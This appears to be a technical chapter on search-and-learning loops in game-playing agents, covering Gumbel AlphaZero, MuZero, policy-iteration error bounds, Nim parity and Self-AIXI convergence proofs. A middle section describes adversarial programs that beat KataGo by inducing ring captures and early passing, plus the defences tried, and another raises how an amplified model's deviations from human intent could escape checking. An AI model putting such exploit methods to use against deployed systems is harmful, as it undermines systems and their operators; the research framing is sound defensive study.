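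The program then divides its simulations among these candidates by *sequential halving*. It gives each candidate an equal share, drops the worse half and repeats. With four candidates and 16 simulations, for example, each candidate could get two simulations, after which the best two would get four more each. According to *MiniZero* (2023), an open comparison of these algorithms, the program finally plays the action with the highest

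g(a) + logit(a) + σ(q(a))

where q(a) is the search's value for the action and σ is any increasing function.

The guarantee follows from this score. Without the last term, the program would play an action a sampled from the old policy. Suppose adding the last term changes the choice to b. Since a had the higher total before, b can overtake it only if σ(q(b)) is greater than σ(q(a)), which requires q(b) to be greater than q(a). Each change of action therefore raises the value, so the average value cannot fall.

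Most actions may have no visits, so the program can't train on visit counts. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026), which uses Gumbel AlphaZero, explains that the training target instead combines the search's values for visited actions with the value network's estimates for the others. Danihelka and colleagues report that their algorithms matched the best earlier results in Go, chess and Atari, and significantly outperformed earlier methods when simulations were few.

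The guarantee holds only if the action values at the root are accurate, as *Unitary Synthesis of Clifford+T Circuits with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. If the search still returned 0.7 for B, the Gumbel method would shift the policy towards B. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) applies the method to tasks with continuous actions, such as moving a joint by any angle. It draws a few candidate actions from a learned distribution and also relies on accurate action values at the root.

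Oren and colleagues developed a policy update that accounts for inaccurate values. It shrinks each action's estimated advantage (its Q-value minus the policy's average) by the factor τ²/(τ² + σ²) from the discussion of selected errors, where σ is now the typical error of the advantage. It then multiplies the action's old probability by an exponential function of the shrunken advantage and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. An action with a high but unreliable value therefore gains less probability than one with a slightly lower, reliable value. In a set of tests that included adding it to Gumbel AlphaZero, the update improved aggregate performance, including in 9×9 Go and chess. The derivation assumes that errors are independent and average to zero, so the update does not correct a predictor that overrates a whole class of positions.

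### How far from optimal the loop can stay

In practice, training does not reproduce the search results exactly. Let η be the largest error that training adds in one round. If the old estimate has an error of at most ε and the agent searches every branch to depth d, the new estimate has an error of at most γ^d ε + η. Over many rounds, the effect of the first estimate disappears, and the limit on the error settles at η/(1 − γ^d). Putting this into the earlier limit on the loss from lookahead gives

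2γ^d η / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ^d))

For one-step lookahead, this is 2γη/(1 − γ)², the standard limit for approximate policy iteration, which alternates between estimating the value of a policy and improving it. Efroni and colleagues prove the multi-step version for methods that also follow the new policy for some steps before updating the estimate.

The table compares this limit with the earlier one for a single fixed estimate, again with γ = 0.9. The error is 0.1 in both cases, but in the last column every training round adds an error of that size.

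| Depth d | Largest loss with one fixed estimate | Largest long-run loss with repeated training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 18.00 |
| 5 | 1.18 | 2.88 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 1.07 |
| 14 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The limit of 18 guarantees nothing, since no agent in this problem can lose more than 10. The limit is so high for one-step lookahead because each round keeps up to 90% of the previous round's error and adds its own, while a twenty-step search keeps at most 12%. To guarantee a loss of 0.5 or less, the agent now has to search 16 steps ahead instead of 14.

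If each search may also choose an action whose lookahead score is δ below the best, the limit rises by δ/((1 − γ)(1 − γ^d)). For δ = 0.05, this adds 5 at depth one, 1.2 at depth five, and at least 0.5 at any depth.

### Combining lookahead with value updates

These limits hold only if the program trains on values that the search has backed up. Efroni and colleagues found that a natural alternative can increase the error. In that alternative, the program uses d-step lookahead to choose a policy, follows it for m steps, and trains on the rewards it collects plus its old estimate of the state it reaches. The search improves the policy, but the update doesn't use the search's values.

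When γ = 0.9, d = 2 and m = 1, the agent in their example can move from the start to state G for a reward of 1 and then receive 1 at every later step, for a total value of 10. It can instead move to state H for a reward of 1.9 and receive nothing afterward. From H, it can stay or move to a final state. The old estimate is −10 for H and 0 for every other state, so the largest error is 10.

Two-step lookahead gives both moves a score of 1.9. For the move to G, the score includes only two rewards of 1. For the move to H, it leaves out the estimate of −10 because the planned path continues to the final state. If the agent breaks the tie by choosing H, the natural update uses the old estimate of H and sets the value of the start to 1.9 + 0.9 × (−10) = −7.1. The optimal value is 10, so the largest error has grown from 10 to 17.1.

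In general, this method multiplies the largest error by up to γ^m + γ^d, which is 1.71 here. With m = 1 and γ = 0.9, the agent must search at least 22 steps ahead to bring this factor below 1. Following the policy for longer also lowers the factor, which is 0.70 when m = 10 and d = 10.

The repair replaces the old estimate of H with the value that the search has already computed for it, which is 0 because the search found a way to avoid the false loss. The update then sets the estimate for the start to 1.9, and its error falls to 8.1. The factor for the repaired method is γ^d, however many steps the agent follows the policy.

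Efroni and colleagues tested both methods on a grid where an agent moves between cells to collect rewards. The natural method needed up to about ten times as many simulated steps to converge as the repaired one. It still converged in the tests without noise, and they say they have not proved that it ever fails to. When they added random errors to the value updates, deeper search helped both methods but helped the repaired one more.

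Some programs used the repair before this analysis. A 1999 chess-learning method by Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver trained on backed-up search values and outperformed a version that used the raw estimates. Efroni and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo Zero might also gain from using backed-up values. AlphaGo Zero trained on final outcomes, which already avoid much of the problem because they correspond to a very large m. MuZero's target uses a search value after n steps, which is close to the repair.

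### From Expert Iteration to MuZero

Anthony and colleagues tested Expert Iteration against MoHex 1.0, a Hex program with hand-built rules for proving that some moves are inferior. Their own program started with only the rules of the game. With 10,000 simulations per move on a 9×9 board, it won 75.3% of its games against MoHex with the same number and 59.3% when MoHex had ten times as many. Its strength was still rising when training stopped. (MoHex 2.0, which was not available for the comparison, was a stronger program.)

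AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind developed independently, applied the same idea to Go on a much larger scale. It started from random play, used a single network for both policy and value, and did not simulate games from the leaves. DeepMind (2017) reported that it won 100 games to 0 against the earlier version of AlphaGo that had defeated a champion. Its network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. At those ratings, the network alone would be expected to win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search, so even after extensive training, the search remained far stronger than the network it was training. AlphaZero later applied the same method to chess, shogi and Go.

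MuZero trains its learned model to predict only rewards, values and policies, not the next image or board position. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced MuZero, compared play with and without search at many points during training. In the Atari game Ms. Pacman, search improved on the network's own policy throughout training, so it kept providing a better policy for the network to learn from. Longer searches helped much more in Go than in Ms. Pacman.

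### Where planning helps

MuZero uses search to compute training targets, to choose actions during training and to choose actions in the final test. Hamrick and colleagues separated these uses on eight tasks, including Atari games, Go, simulated robots and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Versions that did not use search for targets looked only one step ahead. The scores are medians across the tasks, on a scale where an untrained policy scores 0% and the full program 100%.

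| Where the program uses full search | Score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 46.7% |
| Training targets only | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training only | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both of these and the final test | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search was therefore already in the network by the end of training. Better targets helped most in Go, Sokoban and one of the robot tasks, while in the other five tasks search helped more by leading the agent to more useful states. Searching during the final test made little difference in most tasks but was important in Go and Acrobot, where the agent must swing up a two-part pendulum.

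Training searches limited to two steps gave reasonable results even in Go and Sokoban, as one would expect if repeated training extends the effect of a short search. More simulations during training improved results overall, but too many made them worse in several tasks. Trained agents that used 625 simulations per move in the test scored a median of 4.7 percentage points below those that used their normal budget, possibly because errors in the learned model accumulated.

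In some domains, deep search may not be necessary. *Muesli* (Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues, 2021) matched MuZero's results on Atari. It learns a model during training but chooses actions directly from its policy network. When it updates the policy, it penalizes large changes, much as PUCT does implicitly.

### Iterated amplification

Expert Iteration needs an outside measure of success, such as the result of a game. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed iterated amplification, a related loop for tasks without such a measure. A person divides a hard question into easier ones, has copies of the current model answer them, and combines the answers. The next model learns to give the combined answer directly, then helps the person with harder questions. The person and the copies take the place of the search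 in Expert Iteration, and the model takes the place of the network. The experiments used simple algorithmic tasks, such as finding shortest paths in a graph, with a program in place of the person.

The main objection, which Eliezer Yudkowsky raised in 2018, is that each model may differ slightly from what the person intended, and that these differences may grow when many copies work together and their answers train the next model. Errors eventually make a game-playing agent lose games, but this loop has no outside score to expose them. Christiano replies that the person working with several copies is more capable than the single model being trained, and so can check its work in every round. He also argues that the model need not copy the person exactly, as long as each round preserves its tendency to try to help. His argument therefore depends on whether the person and the copies can detect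 the errors that matter, including those that all the copies share.

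## Errors that repeated training does not remove

An error can persist through any number of training rounds if it keeps the agent from collecting the evidence that would correct it. In the running example, searches of 200 simulations with a prior weight of 50 and c = 0.5 never visit C, so training leaves C's estimated value at 0.2, although its true value is 0.6.

More rounds don't help, because UCT's bonus for a neglected action grows only within a single search, and every search resets its visit counts. The program would try C after about 68 million simulations in one long search, but would never try it if those simulations were split into 340,000 searches of 200 each.

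### Forced exploration

One remedy is to make the search visit actions that look bad. Suppose each search gives every action at least 20 of its 200 simulations, and visits to C return its true value on average. As before, training reproduces the search's mean for each action.

| Training round | Estimate for C without forced visits | Estimate for C with forced visits |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.20 |
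| 1 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

Each search with forced visits removes two sevenths of the remaining error, and C overtakes A, whose value is 0.5, in the fifth round. The table counts only the forced visits, but towards the end of the third search C's score would be high enough for the selection rule to choose it anyway, so the actual correction would be faster.

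With 200 actions, 20 visits each would take 4,000 simulations. AlphaZero-style programs use a cheaper method, which adds random noise to the learned policy at the root during training. In the version that Zhou and Riis (2022) used in *Impartial Games*, the probability of each action becomes

0.75 P(s,a) + 0.25 η(a)

where the η(a) are random probabilities that add up to 1. If the learned policy gives C a probability of 0.001 and the noise gives it a third, C's new probability is 0.084. In the earlier PUCT example, C would then get its first visit after 13 visits to the root instead of 90,000.

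Forced visits correct an estimate only if they return a more accurate value. If the predictor also undervalues the positions that follow C, the correction has to come from finished games. In self-play, though, a player can win from a lost position because the opponent has the same weaknesses and fails to take advantage.

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) measures how often an AlphaZero-style agent wins from lost positions in Connect Four, which has an exact solver. In games the agent played against itself, the solver rated 814 positions as lost for the player to move, but that player won from 117 of them (14%). A value network trained on such results would learn to overrate those positions.

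### The attacks on KataGo

Large errors can remain even in a program that plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned through self-play, as AlphaZero did. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights.

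The attacking program, called the adversary, played against fixed copies of KataGo instead of against itself, and trained only on its own moves. When its search reached a position where it was KataGo's turn, it took the move from KataGo's network. Because the adversary started from random play, it first faced early versions of KataGo, then stronger ones, and finally the latest version with increasing amounts of search.

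The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo a rule against early passing and trained a new adversary against it. The new adversary exploited a different weakness, and its attack also worked against KataGo without the added rule.

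| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last two rates could be off by ten percentage points or more, since each is based on only 50 games. Still, KataGo lost most games even with ten million simulations per move, a search that would take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary used 600 simulations per move, and its training took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's.

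The flaw concerned groups of stones that form a ring. In Go, a player captures a connected group by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary led KataGo to build a large ring and then captured it. For most of the game, KataGo's value estimate put its chance of winning above 99%, and the estimate often did not drop until one move before the capture. The estimates at most leaves of the search tree probably had the same error until the capture was close, so averaging more of them made little difference.

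A Go expert on the team learned the method from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. People have also used it to beat several other strong Go programs.

### Defences against the attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions based on the attack to start 0.08% of its training games. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network that used only 32 simulations per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of its games against the same network when the network used 4,096 simulations per move.

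In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later networks and tried two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they trained a new Go program that used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network. The table shows how a newly trained adversary did against each defence when the defending program used 65,536 simulations per move.

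| Defence | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training from attack positions (network of May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All three adversaries still exploited rings, although the rings differed in size, shape and the stones inside them, which are all variations that people handle easily. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit. This attack beat a network from December 2023 in 91% of games at 512 simulations per move.

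The defences did make attacks harder. After nine rounds of defensive training, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of KataGo's computation, won 81% of games at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096. Finding new attacks to train against took 18 times as much computation as the defensive training itself.

The transformer result shows that this weakness is not limited to convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it, because self-play gives a program little incentive to explore strategies that neither side uses. They did not test this by training a program another way. The newest KataGo network they tested dates from May 2024.

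### What playing strength shows about accuracy

The adversary was a weak Go player that beat KataGo but lost to amateurs, all of them much weaker than KataGo. A program's rating is an average over the positions that arise against its usual opponents, so it contains little information about other positions. If rings of this kind came up in one ordinary game in 10,000 and KataGo lost all of those games, its win rate would fall by 0.01 percentage points, which is too little to detect in any practical number of rating games.

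The limit on lookahead loss depends on the largest error in the value estimates over all states. A high rating is evidence that the errors are small in familiar positions, but it doesn't bound the largest error.

The adversary used thousands of days of processor time to look for weaknesses, but an agent can also reach its predictor's errors without an opponent's help, because its own search favours states that the predictor overrates. This is a particular risk if the agent starts to search more widely than it did in training.

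### Nim and the parity problem

In some games, the network has trouble with the rule that decides almost every position, not just with a rare kind of position as in Go. Zhou and Riis studied Nim, in which two players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The player to move loses against perfect play exactly when the heap sizes, written in binary one above another, have an even number of ones in every column. For example, heaps of 1, 2 and 3 are 01, 10 and 11 in binary, with two ones in each column, so the player to move loses.

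Neural networks have difficulty learning *parity*, which is whether a count is odd or even, from examples. Suppose every heap in a game of Nim has one counter, so the player to move wins if the number of heaps is odd. If one part of the board is hidden and may or may not contain a heap, the visible heaps give no clue to the winner. A network that learns to take account of all the heaps but one therefore does no better than a network that ignores them all, and gradual training has little to build on. In chess, by contrast, seeing most of the board is usually enough for a good guess.

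Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim boards with five, six and seven heaps. With seven, the learned policy was hardly better than random at finding winning moves, and the value network's accuracy stayed near 50%. With five, the value network reached 90%, but a program that called every position won would score at least as well, because at least 90% of all positions are won. The largest heap can have any of ten sizes, and for given sizes of the other heaps, at most one of those ten makes the position lost.

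In a five-heap Nim position with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven counters from the largest heap. The learned policy gave 97.4% of its probability to a losing move that takes eight. The search visited the winning move once in 65,536 simulations (0.0015%) and about nine times in 4.2 million (0.00021%).

The value network correctly rated taking eight as bad, but the policy was not the only problem. The value estimates after the winning move were probably wrong too, because if visits to that move had returned high values, the selection rule would have sent many more simulations there. A program trained on these visit shares would learn to give the winning move almost no probability, so the next search would again rarely visit it.

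Search did better in a six-heap position where the policy was less certain, giving 47.4% of its probability to a losing move. The only winning move had 0.29% of the visits after 1,024 simulations, 54% after 65,536 and 99% after 4.2 million.

Two control experiments support the idea that parity is the obstacle, but neither is conclusive. In the first, Zhou and Riis replaced the network with a lookup table in five-heap Nim. The table's policy was about twice as accurate as the network's, but its value estimates were no better, and the test did not cover seven heaps, where the network did worst. In the second, they changed the rules so that each player owned certain heaps. Under these rules, the player with more counters wins, and the best move is always to take one counter. The program learned this within ten training rounds, but the new game is also simpler in other ways.

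Giving a network more of the game's history can help in Nim. Queen Mary University of London's *NIM*, an online demonstration, compares a network that sees only the current position with one that also sees the previous position. The first tends to stay near chance, while the second can learn to respond to the last move without calculating the parity of the whole board.

### Perfect play in Chomp and Connect Four

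Kong and colleagues found that this remedy did not work in Chomp, a related game played on a grid of squares. A player removes a chosen square and every square below it and to its right, and whoever takes the poisoned corner square loses. Each move may remove a large block, so comparing two positions does not reveal a simple rule. Networks given three recent positions did no better than networks given one, and did worse on some tests.

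Adding the solver's best moves to the training targets helped. The table gives the share of moves that matched the solver's choices in 60 self-play games for each program and board.

| Game | Standard training | With solver's moves | Games without a mistake, with solver's moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9×10 | 61% | 95% | 34 of 60 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | 47% | 100% | 60 of 60 |
| Connect Four | 79% | 85% | 0 of 60 |

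With standard training, the program made at least one mistake in every game on these boards. In Chomp, it usually went wrong on the first move, though it played correctly in sample games on square boards, where a simple mirroring strategy wins. The failure in Connect Four suggests that parity isn't the only obstacle, since players there don't share pieces as they do in Nim and Chomp.

Despite its perfect record on the 10×11 board, the program matched the solver in only 29 of 35 cases when it started from randomly chosen positions. Zhou and Riis call a program a *champion* if it gets the best result from the standard starting position and an *expert* if it plays correctly from every legal position. A champion can win by keeping the game in positions it plays well, and self-play training rewards it for doing so. Solver labels can correct errors outside those positions, but they are available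 only for problems that another program can already solve.

### MuZero's model away from its own policy

In all of these games, the programs searched with the correct rules. A program that learns its model has a further source of error, because it has real data only about the actions it has taken. If the program never takes C, its model of what follows C may be wrong, and forced simulations of C inside that model cannot reveal the mistake.

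In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested this in three deterministic tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. They trained 20 or 30 MuZero agents on each task. They compared the total reward the model predicted with the total the real environment gave for sequences of actions starting from states the agents reached.

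Predictions for the agent's own policy were accurate over a few steps but became worse over longer sequences. Among sequences of the same length, the error was larger for those the agent was less likely to choose. Models from early in training also gave poor predictions for the same agent's later, better policies in the pole and spacecraft tasks. This effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because the test there covered only five steps. A search inside such an early model may reject a better policy because the model predicts the wrong rewards for it.

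He and colleagues then examined how well the model supports planning. To separate the model's contribution from the value network's, they evaluated leaves with random simulations inside the model. When the search gave all actions equal prior probability, it had some success in the pole task but did much worse than the same search with the true environment, and it failed completely in the other two tasks. Results improved when the learned policy guided the search. With enough simulations, the guided search outperformed the policy alone in the pole and spacecraft tasks, but not in Breakout. The complete MuZero program, with its value network, played substantially better with search than without it in all three tasks.

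The learned policy helps partly because it keeps the search near familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. In the pole task, searches guided by the policy had smaller prediction errors than searches without it. But the policy can also keep the search away from an undervalued action such as C. If the model is exact, the program can relax this guidance and explore more widely. A wider search with a learned model also reaches less reliable predictions, so the agent first has to try some unfamiliar actions in the real environment.

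These results come from small tasks and one way of training a model. He et al. note that models trained to predict observations, or to keep their internal states consistent over time, may generalise differently.

### Three faults that look alike

When an agent confidently chooses a bad action, the cause may be a wrong estimate, a wrong model or a wrong reward, and each needs a different remedy.

| Fault | Example with action C | Effect of more search | Remedy |
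|---|---|---|---|
| The estimate is wrong about the reward | C wins 60% of games, but the estimate is 20% | Helps if the search visits C and reaches positions that the predictor judges correctly | Exploration, real outcomes and further training |
| The learned model is wrong about the world | The model predicts a reply to C that never occurs | Cannot correct the model, and may find more false predictions | Data from taking C in the real environment |
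| The reward does not express the goal | C does win 60% of games, but winning is not what the designer wanted | Makes the agent choose C more reliably | A different reward |

KataGo searched with the correct rules of Go, so its errors about rings of stones came from wrong value estimates. Its early passing also came from wrong estimates of who would win. The reward was correct, since KataGo lost those games under the scoring rules it had trained on. MuZero's false predictions for unfamiliar actions were errors in its learned model.

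Comparing the predicted reward with the reward the agent receives can reveal an error in the value estimate, the model, or both. To find the source, a tester can run the same actions through the model and the real environment, as He and colleagues did. If the rewards along the way differ, the model is wrong. If those rewards match and only the value at the end is off, the value estimate is wrong.

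Neither comparison detects a wrong reward. Suppose a designer wants a program that gives beginners instructive games but rewards it only for winning. C wins 60% of the time by setting a trap that ends the game in a few moves, while A wins 50% of the time and leads to longer games that a beginner can learn from. A perfect predictor gives C a value of 0.6, the search returns the same value, and C wins as often as predicted. The designer would still prefer A, and can find the problem only by judging the games by something other than the reward.

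## Convergence conditions for agents that predict their own behaviour

Theorists have studied when an agent is sure to correct an underestimate like C's by analysing idealized agents with unlimited computing power and perfect Bayesian learning. Network size and training time do not limit these agents, so any remaining error must come from how they gather evidence and act on it.

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) introduces Self-AIXI, an agent that values each action by predicting its own later behaviour. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI comes to perform as well as AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans exhaustively. Programs such as MuZero motivated the work. They train a policy to predict the results of their own search, which works well but has little theory behind it.

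### AIXI and Self-AIXI

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, begins with a set of hypotheses about its environment, usually one hypothesis for every environment a computer program could produce. Simpler hypotheses have higher prior weights. After each observation, AIXI multiplies every weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that observation, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1. The weighted average of the hypotheses is the *mixture environment*, ξ. AIXI takes the action that is optimal in ξ, which requires comparing all possible future sequences of actions and observations. AIXI is uncomputable, and the program by Veness and colleagues approximates it with tree search.

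Self-AIXI learns about its environment in the same way, but instead of planning exhaustively it uses another mixture, ζ, over the policies it might be following. It treats its own past actions as data and updates the weights of these policies just as it updates the weights of the environments. At each step it takes the action a with the highest

Q^ζ_ξ(h, a)

This is the predicted value of taking action a now, then behaving as ζ predicts, in the environment that ξ predicts. The *history* h is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. It replaces the state because the environment may depend on anything that has happened.

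Suppose that in the running example C wins 60% of the time if the agent finds a good reply at its next move, and 10% of the time otherwise. The agent gives equal weight to two policies it might be following, one that finds such replies 90% of the time and one that finds them 50%. Each good reply it finds in other positions shifts the weights towards the better policy.

| Good replies so far | Predicted chance of a good reply | Predicted value of C |
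|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.450 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.479 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.503 |

A is worth 0.5, so the agent switches to C after two good replies. AIXI would choose C at once because it assumes it will also choose the best action later.

### One-step lookahead with a learned depth

Self-AIXI is a one-step lookahead agent. It maximizes only over its present action and averages over the actions it expects to take at every later step. It therefore does not have to search for the best later actions, though calculating the average is still far beyond any computer when the set of hypotheses is this large.

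Self-AIXI gets the effect of deeper search through ζ, without backing up values from one. At each later step the agent will again choose the action with the highest predicted value, and ζ gradually learns to predict those choices. The agent's predicted values therefore come to include the improvements it will make at later steps, much as repeated training extends the effect of a short search.

If ζ predicted the agent's behaviour correctly after every possible history, this process could stop only at an optimal policy. The agent's values would then satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, and a deeper search would find nothing better. But the agent gets data only about the histories it produces.

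### Self-prediction inside tree search

Catt and colleagues tested self-prediction in the tree search program by Veness and colleagues. The original program, which they call MC-AIXI, learns its environment model with *context tree weighting*, a fast method of Bayesian prediction from recent history, and simulates futures with random actions. The modified program, MC-Self-AIXI, uses another context tree to predict its own actions and follows these predictions in the simulations.

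Both programs ran 500 simulations per decision for 10,000 steps in five small domains. The table shows the average reward per step over the last 2,000 steps.

| Domain | MC-AIXI | MC-Self-AIXI |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | −1.00 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.50 |
| 4×4 grid | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Kuhn poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |

Catt and colleagues report a clear advantage for self-prediction in the maze, Tiger and grid domains and no significant difference in the other two, which are easier. Each score comes from a single run, so the table doesn't show how much the results vary by chance. The programs had equal numbers of simulations, not equal time, and predicting every simulated action takes extra computation. With more data and computation, the original program can reach optimal play too.

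The experiment gives only indirect evidence about Self-AIXI, because both programs kept a full tree search. It shows that a learned policy can be a better source of simulated actions than chance, which was hardly the case for the learned policy in MoGo. Both programs also explored at random in the real environment, which Self-AIXI as defined in the theory never does. The probability of a random action began at 0.2 and fell by 0.1% at each step, for a total of about 200 random actions.

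### The convergence proof

The proof multiplies all values by 1 − γ so that they lie between 0 and 1 when rewards do. With γ = 0.9, a loss of 0.1 on this scale corresponds to a loss of 1 in the earlier tables.

If the set of policies behind ζ includes Self-AIXI's own policy, the agent's predictions about itself approach its true behaviour along the histories it produces as it acts. The proof measures the remaining error by the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the predicted and true probabilities of any set of possible futures. If this distance is 0.01, the predicted value of the agent's behaviour is off by at most 0.01, because values lie between 0 and 1.

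The next quantity is the gain from one maximizing step,

max_a Q^ζ_ξ(h, a) − V^ζ_ξ(h)

where V^ζ_ξ(h) is the value of behaving as ζ predicts from the start. An agent that predicts its own choice correctly has already counted the benefit of that choice, so the gain shrinks as the self-prediction improves. After enough time, its expected size is below any chosen number β. (The printed proof treats the value of taking the best action and then behaving as predicted as identical to the value of Self-AIXI's real behaviour. They can differ while the self-prediction is wrong, but along the agent's own histories the difference vanishes as it improves.)

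A small gain at each step does not yet mean that the agent is close to optimal. Let Δ be the optimal value after a history minus the value of the predicted behaviour. Then

Δ now ≤ gain now + γ × (expected Δ after the action that makes it largest)

The agent may never take the action on the right, and it may wrongly predict what it would do afterwards. To continue, the proof has to relate Δ after such an action to Δ on the agent's usual path.

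### The sensible off-policy assumption

Catt and colleagues do this by assumption. They call a policy *sensible off-policy* if, from some time on, the expected Δ after the worst action is at most 1 + α times the expected Δ after the actions the agent really takes, for some α with

1 + α < 1/γ

Let δ be the largest expected Δ from that time on. The inequality above then gives δ ≤ β + γ(1 + α)δ, and therefore

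δ ≤ β / (1 − γ(1 + α))

With γ = 0.9, α = 0.05 and β = 0.01, the limit is 0.01/0.055, or 0.18. It falls to 0.10 if α is zero and rises to 1 if α is 0.1. A limit of 1 guarantees nothing, because it covers the whole range of possible values. A higher discount factor requires a smaller α. With γ = 0.99, α has to be below about 0.01.

As the agent's predictions about itself improve, β approaches zero, and so does the limit, so Self-AIXI's expected loss compared with AIXI disappears in the long run under the mixture ξ. If the true environment has prior weight w, the expected loss on histories from that environment is at most 1/w times the loss under the mixture. A small w can therefore delay convergence but does not prevent it. For w = 0.001, the loss under the mixture has to fall below 0.0001 before the proof guarantees a loss below 0.1 in the true environment.

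The loss in this result is still the one that the agent's own model predicts. To show that Self-AIXI also earns as much real reward as AIXI would, Catt and colleagues must further assume that the environment model, while learning only from histories that Self-AIXI produces, becomes accurate about the futures that AIXI's actions would produce. Jinke He and colleagues found that MuZero's learned models often fail to meet a condition of this kind, since their predictions were worse for actions the agent seldom took.

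Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI is sensible off-policy except in some exotic cases. They show that it learns to act optimally if some policy in its set can do so in every environment considered and its predicted behaviour eventually does about as well as that policy. They have not yet found an interesting set of environments and policies that meets all the requirements.

### Sink or swim

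The assumption can fail even in a simple situation. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes an agent that wants to move from one island to another. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. The best plan is to jump in and swim, but an agent that isn't sure it would swim may stay on shore and never learn whether it would have.

Suppose staying on shore earns 0.5 at every step. Jumping and swimming take one step each and earn nothing, but the agent then earns 1 at every step on the other island. If it drowns, it earns nothing from then on. With γ = 0.9, jumping and then swimming is worth 0.81. The agent knows all this, but gives equal weight to two policies it might be following. Both stay on shore, but one would swim if it were in the water and the other would sink.

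The predicted value of being in the water is half of 0.9, or 0.45, so jumping has a predicted value of 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405. Staying is worth 0.5, so the agent stays. Each step on shore fits both policies equally well, so their weights never change. If the agent did jump, it would swim, because swimming has the higher predicted value in the water. Jumping is therefore actually worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the agent permanently loses 0.31 because it predicts its own behaviour wrongly.

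The other parts of the proof hold here. The agent's set of policies contains its true policy, its predictions on shore are perfect, and one maximizing step gains exactly zero. But the assumption fails because Δ is 0.31 on shore and 0.45 in the water, a ratio of about 1.45, and the ratio must be below 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Wyeth objects that the assumption "essentially assumes the conclusion", because it builds in the knowledge that the agent would swim, even though the agent has never jumped in.

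An agent that chose its next two actions together would value the plan at 0.81 and cross. If swimming took ten steps and the agent doubted at each one that it would keep swimming, it might need to plan eleven steps ahead. AIXI plans over its full horizon and has no such doubts, though it may still avoid an action because it suspects a trap in the environment.

Doubt about later actions can also be justified. One of Wyeth's examples is a robot cleaning up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its hardware and make it misbehave. AIXI plans its actions and does not predict them, so it would keep returning to such a room, each time planning to behave properly. An agent that predicts its own actions could learn from experience that its plans fail there. Wyeth sees a tradeoff between this ability and the self-trust that the swimmer needs.

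Wyeth proposed a more transparent condition under which the agent would be nearly optimal. The agent would have to be nearly certain of both the true environment and its own way of choosing actions. An edit to the post marks this theorem as broken, because the agent may still underestimate the value of actions it does not take. Wyeth doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

### Exploration at a constant rate

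*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) avoids the assumption by making Self-AIXI explore. With probability 1 − τ the agent takes the action with the highest predicted value, and otherwise it picks an action at random. Every action therefore has probability at least τ/|A| at every step, where |A| is the number of actions. With two actions and τ = 0.01, the agent on the shore jumps with probability 0.005 at each step, so it waits 200 steps on average. Once in the water it almost always swims, and its predictions about itself improve.

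Their proof starts from the same kind of inequality as the original. Let π be the agent's exploring policy and ν the true environment. The loss after a history is the optimal value minus the value of π. It has two parts:

- the gap between the value of π and the value of taking the best single action now and following π afterwards, which Kim and Lee call the one-step optimality gap
- at most γ times the expected loss after the action for which optimal behaviour and π differ most.

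Catt and colleagues apply their inequality once and then need an assumption about the loss after that action. Kim and Lee instead apply theirs again to the loss on the right-hand side, and repeat this L times. Since no loss can exceed 1, the result is

loss now ≤ γ^L + Σ_{l=0}^{L−1} γ^l × (expected one-step gap after l steps)

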